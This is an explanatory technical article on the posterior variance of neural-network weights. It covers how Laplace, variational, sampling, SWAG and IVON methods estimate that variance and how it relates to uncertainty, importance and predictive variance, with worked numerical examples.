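# Posterior variance of neural-network weights as a sign of uncertainty and importance

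## Networks whose weights are probability distributions

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output, such as a class label or a number. Its weights are adjustable numbers. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A weight's posterior variance measures the spread of its distribution after training. Researchers have used it to judge how far to trust an output, which weights to delete and which to protect from change.

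Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. It starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct outputs for the training examples. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that training the same network repeatedly on the same data gives slightly different weights each time, and suggests this variation as a practical way to picture uncertainty in the weights.

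The Bayesian approach to networks dates from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, presented a method that gives error bars on a network's weights and output. Neal (1995), in the doctoral thesis *Bayesian learning for neural networks*, used simulation to draw samples from the distribution of the weights, which earlier work had approximated by a Gaussian.

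### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian training begins with a prior, a probability distribution that the modeller assigns to the weights before seeing the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, which makes very large weights improbable. Choosing a prior is awkward because, as Neal observed, a prior over network weights has no obvious relation to what people already know about a problem.

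The likelihood is the probability of the observed training outputs under a given setting of the weights. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here w stands for all the weights and D for the training data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data. The denominator p(D) only rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. If the noise in the outputs is Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the squared-error training loss up to constants, so weights that fit the data well have a high likelihood. A Gaussian prior then acts like weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

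A Bayesian network's prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior. Every setting of the weights yields its own prediction, and each prediction counts in proportion to the posterior probability of its setting:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) describes this average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks, which cannot be computed exactly for a network of practical size. Software therefore draws a finite number of weight settings and averages their predictions. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 draws from an approximate posterior that treats the weights as independent Gaussians. Many practitioners instead train several networks separately from different random starts and average their predictions. According to *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), these deep ensembles are a strong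 baseline for predictive uncertainty but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy, or because the training data leave the right weights undetermined. The first kind is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could remove it. In Valdenegro-Toro's examples, measurements of a table with the same ruler stay noisy however many one takes, while a classifier trained on 100 dogs and a single cat fails on many cats but improves with more cat pictures.

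The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the parameters after training. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) describes how the total variance of a numerical output accordingly splits into the average noise variance and the variance of the mean prediction across weight settings.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a chosen model.

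### A model with three weights

A model small enough to solve by hand contains all of these quantities. It has no hidden neurons, only three weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + noise

In each example, exactly one feature x is on (1) and the others are off (0). The noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Of the 100 training examples, 98 have the first feature on, 2 have the second, and none has the third.

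The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is one over the variance. *BAM* (2022) derives that the posterior precision of a single weight equals its prior precision plus the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. Because the features never occur together, this rule applies to each weight separately, and here the posterior precision is one plus the number of examples in which the weight's feature is on.

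| Weight | Examples with its feature on | Posterior precision | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 98 | 99 | 1/99 ≈ 0.01 | 0.10 |
| w₂ | 2 | 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0.58 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This rule does not depend on the observed outputs. The variance of w₁ is 1/99 whether the first feature raises the output by five or has no effect. The outputs affect only the posterior mean, which is the sum of the outputs seen with the feature on, divided by the precision. If those outputs average 3 for both the first and second features, the posterior mean is 2.97 for w₁ and 2 for w₂, while that of w₃ stays at its prior value of 0.

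The third weight has no effect on the training outputs, because its feature is off in all 100 examples and the product w₃x₃ is zero whatever the value of w₃. But for a new input with the third feature on, the prediction is w₃ plus noise, so the weight's full variance of 1 passes into it. That variance is correct, since the training examples contain no information about what the third feature does. For an input with the first feature on, uncertainty about the weights contributes a variance of only 1/99. The noise adds a further 1 in either case.

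In the tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks*, Mullachery, Khera and Husain (2018) trained a classifier with five hidden units on winning numbers from the US Powerball lottery, to decide whether a number came from the first or the third place on a sorted ticket. Zero is not a valid lottery number and never occurred in training. When they gave the network a zero, its output was extremely uncertain about both places.

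More data of the same kind would not reduce the variance of w₃. With 10,100 examples in the same proportions, the variance of w₁ would fall to 1/9,899 and that of w₂ to 1/203, but that of w₃ would remain 1. A single example with the third feature on would halve it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this kind of uncertainty does not fit the usual division into noise and uncertainty that more of the same data can remove. In its noiseless construction, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity with two equally likely values. No amount of data from the ordinary source reveals that quantity, but one observation of another kind does. Defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could remove is therefore safe only if the data can include examples of the missing kind.

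### Marginal and conditional variance

When a network has several weights, the variance of one weight can be marginal or conditional. The marginal variance is the weight's variance when all other weights are free to vary too, and the conditional variance is its variance when all other weights stay fixed. Unless a text specifies otherwise, "posterior variance" usually means the marginal variance.

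The posterior covariance matrix has the marginal variances of the weights on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of weights elsewhere. Its inverse is the precision matrix, and for a Gaussian, the conditional variance of a weight is one over that weight's diagonal entry in the precision matrix. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) gives the posterior precision matrix of a linear model with noise variance 1 as the prior precision matrix plus XᵀX, where each row of X is one training input. The same algebra applies to a network that keeps its randomly drawn hidden weights fixed and treats only its output weights as uncertain, as in *Barron-Wiener-Laguerre models* (2026).

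Textbooks commonly report each weight's marginal uncertainty. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), for instance, takes the square root of each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix and reports a fitted weight as 1.74 ± 0.13.

In the three-feature model, each weight's marginal and conditional variances are equal because the features never occur together, so the precision matrix has zeros off its diagonal. The variances differ if, for example, two features are always on together. With 98 such examples and the same prior and noise, the precision matrix has 99 in both diagonal entries and 98 in the other two. Each weight then has a conditional variance of 1/99, about 0.01, but a marginal variance of 99/197, about 0.50. The data closely determine the sum of the two weights but not how that sum is divided between them. Someone who looked only at the marginal variances would conclude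 that the model had learned little from the data, although its prediction for an input with both features on has a weight-related variance of only 2/197, about 0.01.

Full-sized networks have the same property in a stronger form. Exchanging two hidden neurons, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out more generally that one usually cannot work back from predictions to parameters, so uncertainty in the parameters need not match the predictive uncertainty that new data would remove. The paper also finds that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty using densities, information and variances, and have treated these distinct quantities as the same.

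### Three readings of a weight's variance

In the lottery tutorial, Mullachery and colleagues plotted the posterior of each weight in their network and interpreted the plots by eye. They described a weight with a narrow distribution as "decidedly certain" and less sensitive to variations in the input, and weights with wide distributions as "highly sensitive to the input data". The first description is close to the definition of a narrow posterior. The second confuses the width of a weight's distribution with the sensitivity of the output to that weight, meaning the derivative of the output with respect to the weight at a given input. In the three-feature model, the output has zero sensitivity to w₃ on every training input, so the training data do not constrain w₃ and its distribution is the widest of all.

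Behind such descriptions lie three separate claims about what a large variance means.

One interpretation is that high variance in the weights is a sign of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro writes that weights with larger variance make the output more uncertain. In the three-feature model, this is true for an input that switches on the third feature, but the same variance has no effect on the output for any other input. The paired features also show that two weights with wide marginal distributions can combine to give a narrow prediction.

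Variance is also used as a sign of importance, though authors disagree about whether low or high variance marks an important weight. Most work treats low variance as the sign. *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) gives the intuition that a low-variance parameter is less uncertain and therefore matters more. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, define importance as inversely proportional to the posterior standard deviation, so that a network learning a new task changes its low-variance weights least. *Dynamic Continual Learning* (2025) similarly adapts learning rates, using either the inverse of the variance or a signal-to-noise ratio, which also accounts for the weight's size.

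In the small model, moving w₁ by 0.5 from its posterior mean raises the negative log posterior (the training loss plus the penalty from the prior) by about 12.4. The same move raises it by 0.375 for w₂ and by 0.125 for w₃, and the increase for w₃ comes entirely from the prior. Low variance thus identifies weights that sharply raise the negative log posterior when moved, but deleting them does not necessarily do much harm. If the first feature had no effect, the posterior of w₁ would be centered close to zero with the same variance of 1/99, and setting the weight to zero would do almost no harm.

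*Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) ranks parameters the opposite way, scoring each by its contribution to the variance of the output, averaged over the training data. A larger variance in the parameter raises its score, but only to the extent that the output responds to that parameter. By this measure, w₃ scores zero. "Important" therefore means here that the weight contributes to the variance of the output, whereas in the other line of work it means that disturbing the weight harms the network's performance. A weight can meet one definition without meeting the other.

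A weight can determine a network's output without making it vary much. The remaining claim, that high-variance weights decide an output, draws on an observation by Blundell and colleagues that weights with greater uncertainty bring more variability into a network's decisions. For an input with the first feature on, w₁ alone determines the predicted value, and w₁ has the smallest variance of the three weights. Across 100 settings of the weights drawn from the posterior, the prediction hardly moves, because w₁ is nearly the same in every draw. For an input with the third feature on, w₃ determines the prediction and also supplies all of its spread across the draws. The input changes which weight determines the prediction, while the variances stay the same.

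## How the variance of a weight is computed

In the three-feature model, a simple count gives the exact posterior variance of each weight. The output of a network with hidden neurons depends on products of weights and on nonlinear functions of them, so the network's posterior is not Gaussian and its covariance matrix has no exact formula. Researchers approximate the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it or by drawing samples from it. These approximations measure different kinds of spread, and their variances for the same weight can differ severalfold.

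### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has finished ordinary training. MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys its modern versions and introduces a software library for them.

Let L(w) be the negative log posterior up to a constant, that is, the summed training loss plus the penalty from the prior. Near the trained weights ŵ, a second-order expansion gives

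L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so under this quadratic approximation it is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and precision matrix H. The inverse of H is the covariance matrix, and its diagonal contains the marginal variances of the weights. A weight has a small variance if moving it away from its trained value raises the loss steeply even after the other weights adjust to compensate.

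The exact Hessian causes trouble in a network. Training rarely stops precisely at a minimum, so the loss may curve downward in some directions, and a negative precision has no meaning. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative curvature for the common losses:

G = Σₙ Jₙᵀ Λₙ Jₙ

In the Gauss-Newton matrix, Jₙ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to every weight at training example n, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The prior adds its precision to the diagonal. Another common choice is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, the software draws labels from the network's predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of the log-likelihood for each label, and averages the pairwise products of the gradient's entries. Daxberger and colleagues note that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are the same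 for common likelihoods. The "empirical Fisher" is a different matrix that uses the actual training labels.

In the three-feature model, the sensitivities are the features and Λₙ is 1, so G is XᵀX. Adding the prior gives precisions of 99, 3 and 1, and the Laplace approximation is exact. In a two-class classifier, Λₙ is instead p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 for an example on the boundary between the classes and about 0.01 for one that the network classifies with 99% confidence. If the two examples have equal sensitivities, the confident one adds about a twenty-fifth as much precision. The variances in a classifier therefore depend on the fitted predictions as well as the inputs.

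The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian H, which has D² entries for a network with D weights. With millions of weights, H is too large to store, let alone invert. The shortcut that needs the least computation is to compute only the diagonal entries of H and take the reciprocal of each, which gives the conditional variance instead of the marginal one.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) is a less drastic approximation. It approximates each layer's block of the matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have 10¹² entries, while the two factors have a million entries each. KFAC keeps correlations between weights in the same layer but drops those between layers.

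Software can also restrict the approximation to some of the weights. By default, the library of Daxberger and colleagues treats only the last layer as uncertain. This setting gives all earlier weights a variance of zero, however little the data constrain them.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference fits a distribution q to the posterior by optimisation. In the mean-field version, q is a separate Gaussian for every weight, and training adjusts each Gaussian's mean μ and standard deviation σ.

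The approach grew out of work on data compression. Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Graves (2011) treated fitting a network as a search for the shortest description of the training outputs. This description consists of the weights and the errors that remain once the weights are known. Writing each weight to many decimal places makes the weights' part of the description longer, but a rough value is enough if changing the weight barely affects the loss.

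The quantity to minimise has the same two parts:

F = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to q, which measures how far q is from the prior. The second is the average negative log-likelihood of the data over weights drawn from q. Minimising F is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between q and the true posterior, because the two differ only by log p(D), which does not depend on q. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the first term. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, so training does this only if the second term falls by at least as much.

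*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* introduced an algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, that minimises F with the same gradients as ordinary training. It stores σ indirectly, through an unrestricted number ρ:

σ = log(1 + exp(ρ))

This keeps σ positive whatever value ρ takes. A ρ of 0 gives a σ of 0.69, and a ρ of −3 gives 0.049. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian random number ε for every weight.
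2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Compute the cost f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
4. Compute the gradient for the mean, ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ.
5. Compute the gradient for the spread, (∂f/∂w) · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
6. Subtract a small multiple of each gradient from μ and ρ.

Ordinary backpropagation gives ∂f/∂w, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is the derivative of σ with respect to ρ. In the paper, F is meant to be minimised but is printed with its signs reversed. The paper's update steps still go in the correct direction, as do the ones here.

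The algorithm learns how wide a weight's distribution can be from the product of ∂f/∂w and ε. If the loss curves sharply, a draw above the mean meets a positive gradient and a draw below it meets a negative one, so the product is positive on average and pushes σ down. The log q term pushes σ up, and training settles where the two effects balance.

When the data are split into M small batches, the loss for each batch must include only a share of the KL term, or the prior would be counted M times. An equal share of 1/M works. The paper reports that it also worked well to give the first batch of each pass about half of the KL term and each later batch half as much as the one before.

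Bayes by Backprop fits a mean and a variance σ² for every weight, which doubles the number of trainable values. Graves and Blundell's group both used fitted variances like these to choose which weights to delete. In some networks, mean-field training leaves the posteriors of many weights close to the prior.

### Sampling from the posterior

A sampler draws many weight settings from the posterior, with each region represented in proportion to its probability. The variance of a weight is the variance of its values across these draws. This is a marginal variance, because the other weights also change from draw to draw, and it does not require assuming that the posterior is Gaussian.

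Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal used for networks in his thesis, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. To make one draw, the algorithm gives the ball a random momentum and follows its path in many small steps, each of which needs a gradient. If the total energy is lower at the end of the path than at the start, the algorithm accepts the new position. If the energy has risen by ΔE, it accepts with probability exp(−ΔE) and otherwise stays at the old position. This test corrects the errors introduced by the finite steps.

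Langevin dynamics replaces the long path with a single noisy step:

w ← w − (η/2) ∇L(w) + √η ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise, drawn anew for every weight at each step. The update is gradient descent plus this noise, which keeps the weights moving instead of ending at one setting. They move farthest where the loss is flat. Versions for large datasets estimate the gradient from a small batch and usually omit the acceptance test, so their draws follow the posterior only approximately.

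Estimating a variance accurately takes many draws. With 100 independent draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimate is still about 14% of the true variance. Successive draws from a sampler are not independent, which usually makes the error larger.

Variance is also hard to interpret because hidden neurons are interchangeable. Suppose two of them have incoming weights of 1 and 3, each with a local variance of 0.01. Swapping the neurons makes the first weight 3 and the second 1. A sampler that visits both arrangements equally often gives a variance of 1.01 for each weight, while one that stays in a single arrangement gives 0.01. The correct marginal variance under the full posterior is 1.01, but almost all of it comes from the arbitrary numbering of the neurons.

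Izmailov and colleagues took HMC furthest in 2021, when they ran it on modern image and text networks with hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and used the full training set for every gradient. Averaging over the draws gave more accurate predictions than standard training or deep ensembles, but the Bayesian networks lost this advantage and did surprisingly badly when the test data changed. Deep ensembles came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field inference did. These comparisons concern the networks' outputs, so they do not establish that any method that takes little compute recovers the variance of an individual weight.

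### The spread of the training path

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the variance of each weight from the values it takes during training. After the loss has levelled off, training continues with a fairly high learning rate, and the weights keep moving because each small batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. At intervals, SWAG updates a running average of each weight and of its square. The variance of a weight is the average of its square minus the square of its average. SWAG also stores the most recent deviations from the average to estimate how the weights vary together.

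The reasoning is that random noise in training moves the weights farther in flat directions than in steep ones, and the posterior is also wider in flat directions. But the learning rate and batch size also affect how far the weights move. Doubling the learning rate can make the weights vary more without changing the posterior.

SWAG needs little extra computation but a lot of storage. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied it to a small language network with 9.9 million weights that classified film reviews as positive or negative. SWAG stored 208 million numbers, about 21 for each weight.

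### Why the methods disagree

Even for a perfectly Gaussian posterior, these methods need not agree. Take two weights that each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix Σ and precision matrix P are

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

P = Σ⁻¹ ≈ [5.26, −4.74; −4.74, 5.26]

The marginal variance of each weight is 1, the diagonal entry of Σ. The full Laplace approximation gives this value because it inverts the whole of P and then takes the diagonal. The diagonal shortcut inverts only the diagonal entry of P, 5.26, which gives 0.19.

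Mean-field inference arrives at 0.19 as well, although it never inverts a matrix. If both means are correct and the two fitted variances are v₁ and v₂, the KL divergence from the true posterior is, up to a constant,

½ (5.26 v₁ + 5.26 v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = 1/5.26 = 0.19, and v₂ has the same value. The fit is narrow because this form of the KL divergence is large when q places probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior is concentrated in a thin diagonal ellipse. Two independent Gaussians with variance 1 would often produce a high value of one weight together with a low value of the other, which is very unlikely under the posterior.

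| Method | What it computes | Variance of each weight in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full Laplace | Diagonal of the inverted Hessian | 1 |
| Diagonal Laplace | One over each diagonal entry of the Hessian | 0.19 |
| Mean-field inference | Variance of the best-fitting independent Gaussian | 0.19 |
| HMC | Variance across posterior draws | 1, given enough draws |
| SWAG | Variance along the training path | Depends on the learning rate and batch size |

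The conditional variance here is 1 − r², where r is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.99 it would be only about 0.02. The marginal variance of 1 and the conditional variance of 0.19 are both correct, but they are different quantities, so it is a mistake to call both "the posterior variance" and compare them directly.

An approximation that treats weights as independent can also understate or overstate the uncertainty in combinations of weights. The sum of the two weights has a true variance of 3.8, and their difference has a true variance of 0.2. Mean-field inference gives both a variance of 0.38, which is a tenth of the true value for the sum and almost twice the true value for the difference.

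### IVON: variances from the optimiser

For networks with hundreds of millions of weights, the simplest way to obtain a variance for every weight is to let the optimiser maintain it. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, presented such an optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It is a mean-field method, but it replaces the separate training of ρ with a running estimate h of each weight's curvature. The variance follows directly:

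σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here h is the curvature of the average loss per example, δ is the strength of weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples. In the three-feature model, w₁ has an average curvature of 98/100. With λ = 100 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives the exact variance, 1/99.

At every step, IVON draws a set of weights w from the current Gaussians and computes the gradient g at that point. Its curvature estimate for each weight is

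ĥ = g (w − μ) / σ²

As in Bayes by Backprop, gradients tend to have the same sign as the displacement from the mean when the loss curves upward. A single estimate of the curvature is very noisy and may be negative, so IVON blends it into a slow running average and adds a term that keeps h + δ positive. It then moves the mean by the gradient divided by h + δ, so it takes smaller steps in directions where the loss curves sharply.

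Shen and colleagues used IVON to train versions of the language model GPT-2 with up to 773 million weights from scratch. They describe the time and memory required as nearly identical to those of the standard optimiser AdamW, but they measured a modest overhead for the 355-million-weight version, which took 44.7 hours instead of 37.5 and used 27.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 23.7. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which had taken hundreds of TPUs to compute. The winning entry combined several separately trained Gaussians, which, unlike a single Gaussian, can represent a posterior with several peaks.

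The starting value of h matters because it sets the initial noise. In an image classifier that Shen and colleagues trained, a starting value of 0.5 led to 92.7% accuracy. With 0.001, the weights were so noisy that the network learned nothing and stayed at about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports a comparison on a network with only 83 weights and 200 training examples, in which IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts even after an extensive search for good settings. The paper used this test to promote a rival method and did not train with small batches, so the result shows that IVON can fail badly on small problems but does not give a general failure rate.

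The curvature estimates may also hardly move from their starting value, which is a more serious problem for comparing weights. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) used IVON on two language models with about 7 billion weights each, after first fine-tuning them on about 2 million worked answers. The paper then examined the curvature estimates in one of the models, and fewer than 8% of them differed from the common starting value by more than 10%. A 10% change in h changes the standard deviation by only about 5%, so nearly all weights had almost the same variance, and ranking them by variance would have sorted them mostly by small fluctuations.

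Venkatkrishna and colleagues then trained the models on automatically checked answers to mathematics problems, using IVON to generate random variations of the weights to test. Starting this stage with the curvature from fine-tuning worked no better than starting from a constant. But fixed, uniform noise of the same overall size performed worse than noise that IVON continued to adapt, so the variances adapted during this stage were of some use.

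IVON keeps the variances using the same amount of optimiser memory as AdamW. Drawing one set of weights per step raised the time per step from 2.72 to 2.76 minutes on eight H200 GPUs, and drawing four sets raised it to 4.18 minutes. The researchers attribute the larger increase mainly to software designed to run one model at a time.

The choice of λ also makes the variances somewhat arbitrary. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) describes λ as an effective number of training examples that users may set above the true number to stabilise training. For given curvature and weight decay, a tenfold larger λ makes every variance ten times smaller. The weights keep the same order by variance, but when λ is above the true number of examples, the absolute variances no longer describe the posterior for the data actually used.

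### Posteriors for fine-tuning adapters

Most Bayesian work on large language models avoids the full set of weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has only a few columns, and A has the same number of rows. This number is the rank. With a rank of 8, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

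In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to such adapters in LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The adapters had about 6 million weights, so their full Hessian would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and take up about 144 terabytes at 32-bit precision. They therefore used KFAC, treating each adapter's two matrices, A and B, as separate layers. Each adapter matrix in the attention layers still had one factor of 8 by 8 and another of 4,096 by 4,096, so they also compressed the larger factor to low rank. Because the procedure runs after fine-tuning, it leaves the trained adapter unchanged.

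Later work varies both the curvature estimate and the set of parameters treated as uncertain. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) compares diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature in a smaller space inside the adapters. The Kronecker version is feasible there, although its storage per layer grows with the fourth power of the rank if it keeps the full factors. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes similar curvature estimates at a fixed checkpoint, without fine-tuned adapters.

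*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks several of these methods on text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The methods assign variance to different things. BLoB uses Bayes by Backprop to learn a separate variance for each entry of the matrix A. ScalaBL learns a distribution in a space with as many dimensions as the adapter's rank. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) searches for the largest single global noise level that keeps accuracy on a reference dataset within a set tolerance, and learns no individual variances. A TFB variance measures how much noise the adapter as a whole can tolerate, so it cannot be used to compare one weight with another. Outside this benchmark, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a variational method for models with up to 30 billion weights.

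Variances for A and B are not yet variances for the weights that the network uses. Consider a rank of 1, where a weight of the correction is the product of one entry b of B and one entry a of A. If a and b are independent, then

Var(ab) = Var(a) Var(b) + E[b]² Var(a) + E[a]² Var(b)

If a has a mean of 1, b has a mean of 2, and each has a variance of 0.1, the weight has a variance of 0.51. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a simpler formula that keeps only the product of the variances, summed over the rank. This formula is exact when both factors have a mean of zero, but here it gives 0.01.

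The conversion also makes the weights correlated, even when the factors are independent. A second weight that shares a but has its own b, with the same mean and variance, has a covariance of 0.4 with the first, or a correlation of about 0.78. When only A is uncertain, as in BLoB, the resulting distribution is also degenerate. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) derives a low-rank covariance matrix for the full weights, so the variance is exactly zero in every direction in which the adapter cannot change the weights. The original weights W₀ have no variance either, because these methods treat them as fixed.

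### Low-rank networks and Bayesian routers

Toure and Stephens use the same kind of factorisation but train the whole network this way from the start. Each weight matrix is a product ABᵀ, and Bayes by Backprop fits an independent Gaussian to every entry of A and B. The weights are correlated because they share factors. A 256 by 512 weight matrix needs 262,144 means and spreads under ordinary mean-field inference, but 24,576 at rank 16. However, the method excludes every matrix of higher rank before seeing any data. All the posterior's probability therefore lies on a surface with zero volume in the full space of weights, which is why the researchers call it "singular".

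For the film-review classifier, the low-rank posterior had 1.5 million trainable numbers and took 8.2 minutes to train. Ordinary Bayes by Backprop had 19.8 million and took 23.1 minutes, and an ensemble of five networks had 49.6 million and took 64.7 minutes. In a controlled timing test, the low-rank version needed 5.88 seconds per epoch and ordinary Bayes by Backprop 6.45, so most of the difference in their total training time did not come from faster individual steps. The memory saving was more robust, at 358 megabytes instead of 721.

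Another way to limit the computation is to treat only one critical component as uncertain. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few of many subnetworks. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) tests several Bayesian routers in a model with 3 billion weights. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a weight matrix to get a score for each subnetwork, then turns the scores into probabilities. Some versions, including one based on SWAG, give the router's weights a distribution. Others keep the weights fixed and use a small additional network to predict a mean and a spread for each token's scores. Unlike a weight's posterior variance, this spread changes with the input, and the scores can be uncertain even though the router's weights have no variance.

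## From uncertain weights to uncertain predictions and decisions

The effect of a weight's posterior variance on the output's variance depends on how sensitive the output is to that weight and on how the weight correlates with other weights.

### Predictive variance

Let f(x, w) be a network's numerical output for the input x, ŵ the posterior mean of the weights and Σ their posterior covariance matrix. The vector g(x) contains the sensitivities at that input, one derivative of the output for each weight. For weights near ŵ, the output is approximately linear:

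f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

The first term on the right is constant, so all the variance comes from the second, a weighted sum of the weights' deviations from their means. The usual rule for the variance of a weighted sum gives

Var[f(x, w)] ≈ g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

Each weight contributes gᵢ²σᵢ² to the predictive variance, where gᵢ is the prediction's sensitivity to that weight and σᵢ² is the weight's marginal variance. Each pair of weights also contributes 2gᵢgⱼcᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is their covariance. If the weights are independent, the pair terms are zero and the predictive variance due to the weights is the sum of gᵢ²σᵢ². Noise in the data adds to this variance.

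Suppose that an output depends on three independent weights:

| Weight | Posterior variance σ² | Sensitivity g | Contribution g²σ² | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.08% |
| B | 0.01 | 3 | 0.09 | 69% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 31% |

The total predictive variance is 0.1301, a standard deviation of 0.36. Weight A has 100 times the variance of B but contributes less than a thousandth of the total. The weights rank A, C, B by variance and B, C, A by contribution. The ranking by contribution applies only to this input. If the sensitivity to A were 2 at another input, A alone would contribute 4, about thirty times the total here.

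Correlations can change the result just as much. If B and C had a correlation of 0.9, their pair term would add 0.108 and raise the total to 0.238. A correlation of −0.9 would instead lower the total to 0.022. Mean-field inference would give about 0.025 in both cases because its distributions are narrower and independent.

The formula is exact if the output is linear in the weights, as it is when only the last layer is uncertain and no nonlinear function follows it. Otherwise it is an approximation that gets worse as the posterior gets wider. For the product of two adapter entries worked out earlier, it gives 0.5 instead of the true 0.51. If both entries had a mean of zero, both sensitivities would be zero and the formula would give a variance of zero, although the product still varies. Sampling many weight settings and taking the variance of the outputs avoids this error.

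A third option is to carry means and variances forward through the network one layer at a time. Schodt, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the following rule for a neuron with inputs aᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b, where E is a mean and V a variance:

V[output] = V[b] + sum over i of (V[aᵢ]V[wᵢ] + V[aᵢ]E[wᵢ]² + E[aᵢ]²V[wᵢ])

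In the first layer the inputs have no variance, so apart from the bias, only the last term (the squared input times the weight's variance) remains. In later layers, the other terms add the uncertainty from earlier layers. The rule needs no sampling, but it treats the inputs to each neuron as independent, so it ignores the covariances between them.

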